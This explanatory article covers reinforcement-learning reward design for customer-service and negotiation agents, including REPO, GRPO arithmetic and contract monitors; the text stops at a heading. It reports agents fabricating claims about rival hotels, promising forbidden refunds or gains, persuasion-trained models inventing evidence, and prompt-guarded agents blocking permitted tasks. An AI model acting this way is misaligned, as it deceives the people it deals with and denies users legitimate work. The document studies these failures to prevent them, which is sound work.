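# Combining several reward signals to train language-model agents that must follow procedures and stay within limits

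## How language-model agents are trained on rewards

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls (such as a database query or a payment) and returns the results to it, repeating this until the task ends. Companies use such agents to answer customers, change bookings and negotiate prices, and they need an agent to finish the job and follow the rules that come with it in the same conversation. One way to train an agent to do both is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training adjusts it according to the scores its attempts receive.

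### A refund desk

An *operating procedure*, often called a standard operating procedure or SOP, is a set of ordered steps and conditions. For example, *τ²-Bench* (2025), a public test of customer-service agents, includes a written policy for an online shop's returns desk. The agent must first verify the customer's identity by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Before changing the database, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes.

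A *guardrail* is a rule about what the agent must never say or do. At this shop, refunds go to the original payment method or to a gift card on the customer's profile, so the agent must never send the money elsewhere or promise to. A *scope limit* is a guardrail that confines the agent to certain tasks, tools or services. The retail agent may serve only one customer per conversation, must refuse requests about anyone else, and must hand over to a human if and only if it cannot handle the request itself.

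*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation from this test in which the aims diverge. A simulated customer who had paid for an order with a gift card asked to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent looked up the order, so the payment record was in its context, but it still offered the Mastercard refund, and the customer accepted. Separate code that checks each proposed change against the shop's records then blocked the refund. The agent explained the rule, the customer complained but accepted a refund to the gift card, and the conversation received full marks on the benchmark.

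Code of this kind is useful, but it doesn't change the model, which is just as likely to propose the forbidden refund next time. It also checks only changes to the database, so it did nothing about the promise. Putting the rules in the prompt is not enough either. In tests that Uddin and colleagues ran without their added code, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was given the whole policy and passed 57.5% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only 24.6% on all four of four tries. Not all of those failures were broken rules, but a shop could hardly rely on an agent that passes a task on one try and fails it on another.

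### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Training changes the model itself, and three methods are relevant here. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, gives a compact way to compare them. Each method raises or lowers the probability that the model gives to the tokens (words and pieces of words) of some text. The methods differ in where that text comes from, and in how much and in which direction the probability of each piece changes.

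In *supervised fine-tuning*, the training text comes from demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of every token in them and weights all tokens equally. The returns desk would need transcripts of its best clerks handling both easy and awkward cases, and good demonstrations are hard to obtain in quantity, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in their survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Imitation is also weak for rule-bound work because a transcript in which the clerk refunds the gift card does not show how much worse the Mastercard refund would have been than, say, a clumsy greeting.

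Preference training supplies some of that missing information. Its data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the better one, and people can often make such comparisons more easily than they can write an expert demonstration. The usual method is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). DPO keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. For each reply it computes a gain, the logarithm of the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference, and then minimises

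loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the preferred reply − gain of the rejected reply)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training keeps the model to the reference. The update makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. At the start both gains are zero and a pair has a weight of 0.5. When the term inside σ reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12. For the returns desk, the preferred reply in one pair might be a polite explanation of the gift-card rule, and the rejected reply a cheerful promise of money on the Mastercard. DPO needs no separate scoring model and no new text from the model during training. However, it depends heavily on the pairs. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques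 for Large Language Models*, report that it is prone to overfitting noisy labels and to favouring long replies.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training text. Each complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and it receives a score, its reward. Training requires starting situations and a reward function, but nobody has to write example conversations. An agent also needs an environment that responds, with working tools, a database, and somebody to play the customer, often another language model. *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, contrasts learning from the model's own interactions with the environment with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates trajectories that another policy generated. Teams usually fine-tune on demonstrations first, because reinforcement learning is far more stable when the model already writes coherent, relevant replies.

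A *grader* is anything that produces a score, and graders come in three kinds. A reward model is trained on human preferences between pairs of replies and gives a single reply a number. A judge model is a language model prompted to score a reply or a whole conversation against written criteria. A rule check is ordinary code that tests for a well-defined condition, such as a wrong price or a forbidden word.

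*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes training an agent to negotiate hotel prices, argues that reinforcement learning can be worth the added complexity because it can improve a model beyond its examples, whereas the quality of the data limits what fine-tuning and DPO can achieve. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* isolates one reason. It compared two ways of training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct sampled answers to mathematics questions. One took the samples from the frozen starting model, and the other took them from the model as it stood at that point in training. The two performed similarly early on, but the second later did clearly better, since by then the starting model's answers no longer resembled what the model being trained would write. A rule can check each answer to these mathematics questions, but refund conversations are harder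 to score, and a model that learns from its own attempts can improve only as far as the grader can identify better ones.

### From rewards to an update

The algorithm in most of the recent work is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It samples several rollouts from the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The result is the *advantage*, a measure of how much better or worse a rollout did than a baseline:

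advantage = (reward − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

In this example, the prompt is the request from the customer with the tablet, and the model handles it four times. Each of these rollouts earns one point if the agent files the return and another point if it follows the refund rule in everything it says and does.

| Rollout | Return filed | Rule kept | Reward | Advantage |
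|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: promises the Mastercard refund, never files the return | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| B: files the return and refunds the Mastercard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: refuses the Mastercard refund and ends the conversation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D: explains the rule, files the return, refunds the gift card | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.22 |

The rewards 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a mean of 1, so their differences from the mean are −1, 0, 0 and +1. Their squares add up to 2. Dividing that sum by 3, one less than the number of rollouts, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.82. Dividing each difference by 0.82 gives advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and +1.22. (Dividing the sum by 4 instead of 3 would give ±1.41 for A and D, with the same ranking.) The update then raises the probability of the tokens in D and lowers that of the tokens in A. B and C contribute nothing to the update because their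 advantages are 0.

Two methods limit how far training moves the model. The first is clipping, which GRPO takes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Training compares each token's probability with its value before the update. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit, usually 10% or 20%, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not increase the objective. Without such a limit, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximising the objective would lead to excessively large updates. The second method is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. A reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, so a model that drifts too far can get high scores for bad replies.

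If all four rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from them. For example, if only the refund rule were scored and the model broke it every time, training would have no better rollout to reinforce. Small groups also make the baseline noisy, because one lucky rollout shifts the average for all the others. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but for an agent, each extra sample is a whole conversation with tool calls and a simulated customer, so large groups take a lot of compute.

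PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the remaining reward from any point in the text. If it predicts 0.5 at the start of the refund conversation, a rollout that scores 1 has done 0.5 better than expected, whatever other rollouts scored. Because the prediction changes as the conversation goes on, PPO can also give each token its own advantage. If the prediction drops sharply when the agent offers the Mastercard refund, the tokens in that offer can get a negative advantage, even if the conversation later recovers. *FIPO* (2026) points out that basic GRPO instead gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed.

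The value model gives a finer signal but takes up extra memory, since it is typically about as large as the model in training. Srivastava and Aggarwal count four models that PPO has to hold in memory: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the value model. The value model is also hard to train well, because the grader usually scores only the end of the text and the value model must work out the value of everything before it. GRPO drops the value model and uses extra rollouts instead.

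### Several aims, one number

Under either algorithm, the advantage is a single number that scales the change in a token's probability, which can only go up or down. But the employer wants the return filed, the procedure followed, the guardrails kept and the customer spoken to decently, and a separate grader may score each of these. Training must therefore combine the scores into one number per rollout, or per turn, before each update.

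In the table, rollout B sent a forbidden refund of nearly a thousand dollars to the wrong place, while rollout C broke no rule but didn't help the customer. Most shops would firmly consider one worse than the other, yet both rollouts earned a reward of 1 and received an advantage of zero, so this update does nothing to discourage the forbidden refund.

Other groups can give worse results. Suppose the model had produced two rollouts like A, one like B and one like C. The rewards are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and B's advantage is +0.87. Training now makes the forbidden refund more likely, because B's reward is above the group's mean. Awarding three points for the rule instead of one would separate B from C, but an agent that refuses every request would then collect three points out of a possible four. Which of these mistakes a shop can tolerate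 is a business decision, and if nobody makes it deliberately, the reward weights determine the outcome by default.

The timing of rewards adds a second difficulty. In the older style of training, one prompt led to one reply and one score, so it was fairly clear what the score referred to. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with training an agent, which acts many times, changes what it sees next with each action, and may receive rewards at single steps, at the end, or both. The tablet conversation shows what can go wrong when rewards arrive only at the end. It earned full marks because the money finally went to the gift card. If basic GRPO had trained on that rollout, and the rest of its group had done worse, the update would have reinforced all of the agent's messages equally, including the one that promised a refund the shop does not allow.

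A team handles these difficulties in roughly the following order. It first turns each part of the procedure into something a grader can score. Then it decides how to combine the scores. It can add them with weights, cancel reward when a condition fails, or cap the average rate of violations and let training adjust the penalty until the cap holds. It must also make sure that normalisation, the subtracting and dividing in the formula above, preserves the chosen weights, and that credit goes to the turn that earned it. After that, it gives the model the room it needs to improve on its demonstrations without breaking the rules, and tests for failures the graders missed. Zeng and colleagues had to make many of these choices together for their hotel negotiator, which later talked to real hotels.

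## A complete case: an agent that negotiates hotel prices

Fliggy, the travel platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, phones hotels to ask for lower prices for particular rooms on particular nights. Zeng and colleagues used a method they call Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO) to train a language model to negotiate on these calls. REPO scores each reply with a reward model, a judge model and a set of rule checks, then combines the three scores into one. They published the formula, the agent's instructions, the judge's prompt and samples of the training data, so a reader can trace a rule from the procedure to the reward and then to the trained model's replies.

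### The call and its rules

Every call starts from one or more internal tickets, each naming a room, a date and a target price. On a "beat" ticket, the hotel's current price is already good enough. A further cut would be welcome, but the agent shouldn't push hard if the hotel refuses. On a "lose" ticket, the current price is far too high for the platform's customers. The ticket also gives an acceptable price, above the target, which is the most the agent may agree to.

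The instructions give an example with a target of 100 yuan and an acceptable price of 120. If the hotel offers 90, the agent accepts at once and ends the call. If the hotel offers 110, the agent tries once to bring it down to 100, and accepts 110 if it has already tried. If the hotel offers 130, the agent may try twice to persuade it, with different arguments, before giving up and saying goodbye. The agent may not raise its own offer by more than 10% in a single step. The instructions are contradictory at exactly 120, which completes the ticket under one line but counts as a failure under another, so whoever writes a grader from this procedure has to choose between them.

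Under its guardrails, the agent must not mention internal terms such as "ticket" or "target", treat silence as consent, or promise the hotel direct gains. It must say whether a figure is the selling price, which the guest pays, or the take-home price, which the hotel receives, and it must not convert one into the other by a rule of its own. It must not make up information, and its instructions state that it knows only the target price and the current price. It must also keep to the price negotiation, so it may not offer to contact a colleague, take up another complaint or add the hotelier on the messaging app WeChat.

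### Three graders

The reward model was trained on 6,632 preference samples. Language experts annotated 3,178 of them, and the platform's own sales callers annotated 1,211. Another 1,991 began as demonstrations of full paths through the procedure, which the callers later turned into preference data. Business experts collected the remaining 252 from live calls. Zeng and colleagues wanted this model to grade the qualities of a top caller, which are hard to specify in a judge's prompt.

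In one printed sample, the hotel has just agreed to a change for one room. In the preferred reply, the agent confirms the room, date and price, while in the rejected reply it apologises for the bother and hangs up without closing the deal. In another sample, the agent proposes 105 yuan in both replies, but in the rejected one it calls this the work-order price, which reveals an internal term.

The judge model reads the conversation, starts from a score of 0 and can only deduct.

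| Fault in the reply | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Ignoring an agitated hotelier's feelings, failing to seek a concession from a calm one, using internal terms, overusing filler words, or answering awkwardly | 5 |
| Leaving the agent's scope, offering or accepting more than the acceptable price, or haggling on after the hotel has offered less than the target | 20 |
| Taking silence as agreement, missing an agreement that the hotel has given, or asking for confirmation repeatedly | 30 |

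The size of each deduction reflects how serious the mistake is considered to be. The agent loses six times as many points for wrongly assuming agreement, which could change a hotel's price without its consent, as for a clumsy phrase. One of the small deductions can conflict with the procedure. The judge takes off 5 points when the agent fails to pursue a concession from a calm hotelier, and its prompt makes no exception for beat tickets, on which the agent is supposed to go easy after a refusal.

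The order of scoring creates a larger gap. The judge first scores the earlier part of the conversation, and if it finds a fault there, it returns 0 without scoring the new reply. This is presumably meant to avoid blaming a reply for an older mistake, but 0 is also the best score the judge can give. After an earlier fault, an offer to connect on WeChat therefore gets the same score as a faultless reply.

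The rule checks are mostly regular expressions, patterns that match text. Zeng and colleagues use them to check for leaked reasoning, broken formatting, mixed languages, phrases repeated from earlier in the call, and replies long enough to risk a timeout on the phone line. They also use them for business figures and banned words. The checks are fast, and anyone can audit them by reading the code.

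Some rules appear in more than one grader. The ban on internal terms appears in all three. The preference data contain a pair about it, the judge deducts 5 points for breaking it, and a pattern matches the word "work-order".

### How one score scales another

REPO adds the judge's score to the score from the rule checks and clips the sum, so that anything below −100 counts as −100 and anything above 100 counts as 100. The result then scales the reward model's score:

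adjustment = clip(judge score + rule score, −100, 100)

reward = reward-model score × (1 + adjustment ÷ 100) if the reward-model score is positive

reward = reward-model score × (1 − adjustment ÷ 100) if the reward-model score is negative.

The factor in brackets runs from 0 to 2. The sign changes for negative scores because shrinking a negative number brings it closer to zero, which would give a bad reply a higher reward for breaking a rule. With the change, a deduction always lowers the reward, unless the reward model's score is exactly 0, in which case the other graders have no effect.

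Zeng and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the reward model as the main signal and set a firm limit on the influence of the judge and the rules. With this limit, training can favour a reply that breaks a rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warm, persuasive reply scores 1.0 from the reward model but goes outside the agent's scope by offering to contact a colleague. A plainer reply keeps every rule and scores 0.7. The persuasive reply loses 20 points for the breach, which reduces its factor to 0.8, so its final score is 0.8, still higher than the plainer reply's 0.7.

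Adding 2 to both of the reward model's scores gives the persuasive reply 3.0, which the deduction reduces to 2.4, and the clean reply 2.7. The clean reply now scores higher, although neither reply has changed.

Adding 2 is a fair test because preference training does not determine which score counts as zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one reply beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of replies in the training data the same way and still lead REPO to reinforce opposite behaviour. The table shows the effect of adding four different constants to the scores of the same two replies.

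| Constant added | Breaching reply, before deduction | Breaching reply, final reward | Clean reply, final reward | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −3.0 | −3.6 | −3.3 | Clean |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | Breaching |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Breaching |
| +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | Clean |

A deduction of 20 lowers the reward by a fifth of the score's absolute value. The penalty for leaving scope is therefore 0.2 when the reward model's score is 1.0, 0.6 when it is 3.0, and almost nothing when it is close to zero. In effect, the constant determines how much persuasiveness offsets a broken rule, but the formula doesn't specify its value.

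Scaling has one advantage over adding the scores. If a retrained reward model produced scores twice as large, every final reward would double and the order of the replies would stay the same, whereas a penalty of fixed size would lose half its relative weight. To keep this property, a team would have to choose the zero point itself, for example by shifting the scores so that nearly all plausible replies are well above zero. It would then have to check on real pairs that clean replies score higher. Even then, the largest deduction on the judge's list removes only 30% of a positive reward, so no deduction acts as a penalty that outranks every other reward.

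### What the tests measured

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with REPO and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO, PPO and GRPO. Three human experts, one each in the calling task, language and computer science, agreed on the ratings. They first assessed 30 complete conversations from live operation, with about 240 utterances in total. On a scale from 1 to 5, REPO averaged 4.63, GRPO 4.30, DPO 3.80 and the untrained model 3.43. PPO scored lower than the untrained model.

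The experts also counted the conversations that contained at least one excellent reply. REPO had 20 of 30 and GRPO had 13. If the two sets were independent samples, this difference would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The second set held 45 conversations in which an earlier model had gone wrong. REPO, DPO and SFT each fixed 42 of them, or 93.33%. However, that rate counts a case as fixed even if the new reply has a major problem of its own, and the breakdown separates the methods much more clearly. Converted from the published percentages into conversations, it is:

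| Method | Fixed cleanly | Fixed, minor problem | Fixed, major problem | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 34 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| DPO | 18 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| PPO | 15 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| SFT | 14 | 9 | 19 | 3 |

REPO's 34 clean fixes (75.56%) against GRPO's 20 are the strongest result in the expert evaluation, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A milder concern is that the test may favour the method whose graders include the developers' revisions to the judge and the rules. Developers make these revisions in response to problems seen in deployment, and business experts chose the test cases to cover such problems.

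It is also unclear which part of REPO produced the gain. Zeng and colleagues credit the reward design because all the reinforcement-learning methods had the same training budget and settings, but REPO also drops GRPO's comparison within a group. The GRPO runs also used groups of only three rollouts, which makes their baseline noisy. Zeng and colleagues call the combination of all three graders essential, but the main text has no ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time), so a practitioner can't tell whether the judge, the rules or the multiplication matters most.

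The production test was far larger, covering 9,653 real conversations. Fliggy compared the REPO agent with its existing system, an older design built around recognising the caller's intent. The share of tickets on which the hotel agreed to a price rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, a rate Zeng and colleagues describe as comparable to that of human callers. The share of calls in which the hotel responded after the agent's first utterance rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. Both differences were significant at the 0.1% level.

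These are good results for a business, and real hoteliers are a harder test than simulated ones. The results show that the new agent beats the old system, but not that REPO beats other ways of training the same model. The SFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO versions were left out of the live comparison because they had not met the stability and compliance requirements for launch. Neither metric counted violations, so an agent that won more agreements by making promises or inventing facts would have scored better on task success.

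### Claims about nearby hotels

That possibility deserves attention because of three replies that Zeng and colleagues present as evidence that the trained agent gives better answers than the ones it was trained on. In the first, a hotelier had told the agent to leave the price alone. The agent replied that guests were finding cheaper rooms elsewhere and that a small cut would bring traffic and more orders. In the second, an e-sports hotel had stopped replying. The agent said that the hotel's bookings had been poor, that several e-sports hotels nearby had already lowered their prices, and that the hotel had almost no exposure on the platform. In the third, a hotelier wanted to change the price himself, and the agent told him the current price was getting the hotel little exposure.

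The agent's replies are fuller and more tactful than the training answers, one of which is just a request for the change. But the agent also makes factual claims about rival hotels' price cuts and this hotel's bookings without evidence. According to its instructions, it knew only the target price and the current price, and the printed conversations contain no information about either subject. The claims may still have been true, since a travel platform could well have such data.

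The instructions are part of the cause. They include general sample arguments, such as that a price is high for the district, and their explicit example of a fabricated price is a claim to know a neighbouring hotel's exact figure. The agent gave no figure, but its statement that several specific competitors have cut their prices goes well beyond the sample arguments. Its promise of more orders in the first reply is also close to a promise of direct gains, which the instructions forbid.

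The third reply has a different problem. When a hotel says it will change the price itself, the procedure requires the agent to explain that it can make the change faster and to ask for authorisation. The training answer did both. The third reply, which is supposedly better, argues for a lower price but never asks for authorisation, so it is arguably more persuasive and less compliant.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model behavior that its examples don't show, because it reinforces whatever the graders score highly, and the published graders do little to discourage unsupported claims. In one pair from the preference data, the preferred reply says that nearby hotels are lowering their prices, and the rejected reply is a plain request. In another, a hotelier asks whether he would have any profit left at 83 yuan, and the preferred reply assures him that he would, although the agent doesn't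 know his costs. The instructions for annotators suggest improvements such as a lower price, a better chance of agreement and a more pleasant conversation, but don't mention supporting evidence. The judge's list has no deduction for invented facts, and no listed rule check looks for them. The ban on fabrication apparently relied on the prompt, unlike the ban on saying "work-order", which three graders enforced.

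The supplementary automated evaluations have the same weakness. A GPT-based rater checked fluency, workflow, negotiation and scope. DeepSeek-R1 scored persuasion on 20 held-out dialogues, and the scores it gave rose by about 14 points during training. Its criteria assigned 10 of 100 points to supporting facts and comparisons and 5 to compliance and truthfulness combined, so a convincing but invented comparison could gain more points than it lost.

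Experiments elsewhere suggest that a prompt is a weak defence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. When the juror started out sceptical, the models fabricated about one claim per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. Adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on. Some models identified the unacceptable strategies in their reasoning and then used them.

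Adding a penalty to the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues kept the guidance and subtracted 0.3 for each kind of unacceptable strategy that a judge model detected. After 200 steps, the number of such strategies per trial had fallen by more than half in both models, and both were still more persuasive than at the start. However, the penalty reduced distortions such as fabrication less than it reduced coercive tactics, and this remaining problem is relevant to a negotiator.

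REPO's training pressure is less direct because its reward comes from a model of human preferences between replies, not from the hotel's actual decision. But training on audience preferences can also increase misrepresentation, as El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, using the choices and comments of simulated buyers, and instructed it to stay truthful. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Human readers chose the trained model's pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so a test of sales appeal alone would have shown only an improvement.

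A less obvious cause may be the human examples. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) studied human operators' replies to questions about a referral programme. They split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and could verify only 74.8% of them from the knowledge base and records available to their agent. Many of the rest may have been correct, because an operator can consult customer records that the agent can't open. Similarly, a human who says in a hotel call that neighbouring hotels have cut their prices may have just checked the listings, but a model trained on that sentence learns to say it without checking.

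Stoianov and colleagues therefore built a grader for unsupported claims, which checks the factual claims in an answer against the sources the agent retrieved for it. A second score measures how many of the operator's verified claims the answer covers. They also tested each signal separately, which Zeng and colleagues did not report doing. When coverage was the only reward, a judge flagged 76.7% of text answers for an unsupported claim, a distortion or a broken response rule. When the check against sources was the only reward, the judge flagged 24.8%, but the agent addressed the customer's need less often. Their final reward combined both signals with penalties for specific faults and reduced the share of flagged answers to 8.6%, compared with 13.6% for supervised fine-tuning.

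One of their variants also rewarded resemblance to operators' reply templates, which is roughly what the reward model does in REPO. A judge preferred that variant's style in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. But the judge that looked for unsupported claims flagged 23.5% of its answers, and in a live trial it closed 78.6% of conversations without human help, compared with 84.4% for the final agent. In the later A/B test, professional assessors reviewed 722 of the final agent's conversation segments and found critical errors in 0.7%. Fliggy's comparison includes no equivalent error rate. A support agent is easier to check than a negotiator, though, since most of its answers should come from a document or a record.

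### Repairing the graders after a failure

Zeng and colleagues designed REPO so that developers could correct the agent quickly once it was in use. When developers see a recurring fault, they look for the simplest grader that can detect it. In one case, a call covered several tickets and the agent negotiated only one. Detecting this requires understanding the conversation, so the developers add the case and a penalty to the judge's prompt. When an internal term leaks into the agent's speech, they add a pattern to the rule checks. They then continue training with the revised graders and don't have to collect a large new set of preferences.

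This is practical, and it suits faults that show up in a transcript. But the repair starts only when somebody notices the failure. A missed ticket leaves an obvious gap in the results, but a false remark about a competitor may lead to a sale and go unnoticed. Patterns also match words rather than meanings, so a rule against "work-order" doesn't catch an agent that says head office has told it what price to get.

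Stoianov and colleagues looked for such faults more systematically. Professional assessors reviewed 674 of their agent's answers, and the team turned the recurring errors into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten that flagged the trained agent in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than they flagged human operators. The team then replaced a single general score for rule compliance with these checks and a penalty for missing what the customer wanted. Flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%, and the agent addressed the customer's need more often. The team introduced the checks and the penalty together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, measuring how often each fault occurs directs effort to the common ones.

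To fix the claims about nearby hotels, Fliggy's developers would need to give the judge the same information as the agent, as well as an instruction to punish fabrication. Otherwise the judge couldn't distinguish supported statements from invented ones. If callers do persuade hotels with market data, it may be better to give the agent that data. Stoianov and colleagues did something similar when they passed unverified claims to editors and developers, who added missing rules to the knowledge base and extended the agent's tools.

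The size of the deduction would also matter. If the reward model still raised the reply's score from 0.7 to 1.0 because of the remark about competitors, a deduction of 20 points would leave 0.8, so the reply would still score higher with the false claim than without it. The developers would have to make the deduction larger, move the zero point, or add preference pairs in which the better reply claims only what the agent knows.

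## Turning a procedure into reward signals

The hotel negotiator's instructions banned invented facts, but no listed grader checked for them. A team can find such gaps before training by going through the procedure line by line and deciding how to enforce each requirement and what evidence would show that the agent met it.

### Sorting the requirements

Some requirements describe things that training should maximise, such as correctly filed returns and clear, friendly explanations. Others describe faults, such as forgetting to read back the details of a change. A business can usually tolerate an occasional fault like this, so the aim is to keep it rare. A few actions, such as a payment to the wrong account, are too damaging to allow even occasionally, so software should block them whenever it can detect them before they take effect.

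A single written rule may need both enforcement in code and training. At the returns desk, code can block a forbidden refund, but training has to make the agent unlikely to promise one. The table sorts some of the desk's requirements by which treatment they need.

| Requirement | Treatment | Suitable grader | How the grader tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| File the right return | Maximise | Rule check on the final database | Passes a correct result that the agent reached by breaking rules |
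| Explain things clearly and kindly | Maximise | Reward model, or a judge model comparing replies | Favours length and polish |
| List the details and get an explicit yes | Keep rare | Judge model asked only about this step | Accepts a vague "okay" as consent |
| Never promise a refund to another card | Keep rare | Judge model with the order record | Misses hints, or flags a reply that names the card in order to refuse |
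| Verify identity before changing an order | Keep rare, and block the change | Rule check on the log of tool calls | Misses cases that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Never send a refund to another card | Block | Code that runs before the refund tool | Repeats any mistake in the record or in the coded rule |

The scores should stay separate at this stage. *CXBench* (2026), a test for agents in regulated customer service, gives each conversation one pass-or-fail grade for the business result and another for following the process. A single combined score would not show which of the two failed.

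Using one grader for every task can make a model much worse at some of them. In *RLAR* (2026), Feng, Wang and colleagues used a language model to choose a grader for each training question, such as code for mathematics or a specialised reward model for chat. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of tasks with one strong general reward model, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60.5% to 11.3%. With the selected graders, it rose to 73.6%. However, accuracy also fell, to 42.4%, when the researchers assigned graders to each task by hand, so a sensible match doesn't guarantee a good result.

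Procedures also change. *CARE* (2026) describes a production setting in which a customer-service agent receives its business rules and tools as part of its input, and the correct action changes with them. Graders must therefore score each conversation against the rules the agent had at the time. Otherwise, a judge model that still has last month's refund limit would penalise an agent for following the current one.

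### Blocking an action at run time

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The contracts are formal rules about definite facts, such as which tool the agent is calling, with what amount, and what it has called before. If a call would break a rule, the monitor rejects it and returns a short explanation, for example that the agent must check the refund policy first.

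The evaluation of the monitor used 40 tasks from each of the seven customer-service domains in SOPBench. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks on which the forbidden action did not go through.

| Setup | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% | – |
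| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts checked by code | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer mainly by stopping permitted work along with forbidden actions. This got worse as procedures grew. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent under contracts completed all of it.

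The code also applies the same checks to every model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker Gemini model, safety with the procedure in the prompt fell to 45%, but safety under the contracts stayed at 98%. Training offers no such guarantee, because it makes a forbidden call less likely but still possible. Changing a contract also takes a code edit, whereas changing a trained habit may take another training run. The experiment did not include an agent trained on the procedure, so it shows an advantage over prompting but does not measure any advantage over training.

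Agents still need training even when a monitor blocks their wrong actions. With the weaker model, success under the contracts fell to 68%, because the monitor blocks wrong actions without supplying the right ones. In the healthcare domain, the stronger agent sometimes didn't try again after a block, even though it was free to and had received a message explaining the block. A team that trains with the monitor on should record blocked attempts and penalize them. Otherwise, an agent that proposes a forbidden refund, is stopped, and then does the right thing receives the same reward as one that never proposed the refund.

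### From written steps to a graph

Checking calls one at a time works for simple prerequisites, such as getting confirmation before a change, but it works less well for long sequences. For example, a telecom agent diagnosing a fault may have to ask the customer to change a setting, wait, and check the result before moving on, and these steps may not include any call that changes the account.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured how common such sequences are in the three policies of *τ²-Bench*. Ordered steps made up 54.0% of the telecom policy's requirements, but only 4.7% of the airline's and 3.6% of the retailer's. A retailer may therefore need little more than checks at each change, while a technical support line needs a record of which step the conversation has reached.

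Their record is a graph, in which each node is a step and each edge leads to a step that may follow it. Some nodes are actions by the agent, some are replies from the customer, and some are decisions at which the path branches. Before any tool that changes the account there is an authorisation node. For the returns desk, the main path might look like this:

| Step | The step is complete when |
|---|---|
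| Identify the customer | A lookup by email, or by name and postcode, returns a match |
| Find the order | A tool result shows the order and its payment method |
| Decide whether it can be returned | The order's status allows a return; if not, the path leads to an explanation |
| Read back the details | The agent's message lists the items and the refund method |
| Get consent | The customer's message contains a clear yes |
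| File the return | The tool reports success |

The second column gives the evidence for each step. Kang and colleagues count facts and eligibility only when a tool result confirms them, but they accept the customer's own messages as evidence of choices and consent. An agent therefore can't complete a step just by saying it has done so.

During a conversation, a verifier language model follows the graph from the last recorded position to the first incomplete step, then tells the agent what to do next. With this help, an agent passed 67.5% of 40 telecom tasks on all four tries. The rate was 35% when the verifier had the plain policy text instead of the graph, and 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt but no verifier. Most of the gain required both the graph and the separate verifier.

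These results concern guidance at run time, but the same walk could provide a training signal, because it identifies the turn at which the agent moved past an incomplete step. Graphs also help produce the correct answers graders need. *SAGE* (2026) converts service procedures into graphs and uses a rule engine to work out the right path from the customer's system records. Graphs can also prevent violations. One of the agents in *Beyond IVR* (2026) receives the instructions and tools for only one node at a time, so the reward doesn't need to penalize the use of tools it doesn't have.

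### An ordering rule as a cost

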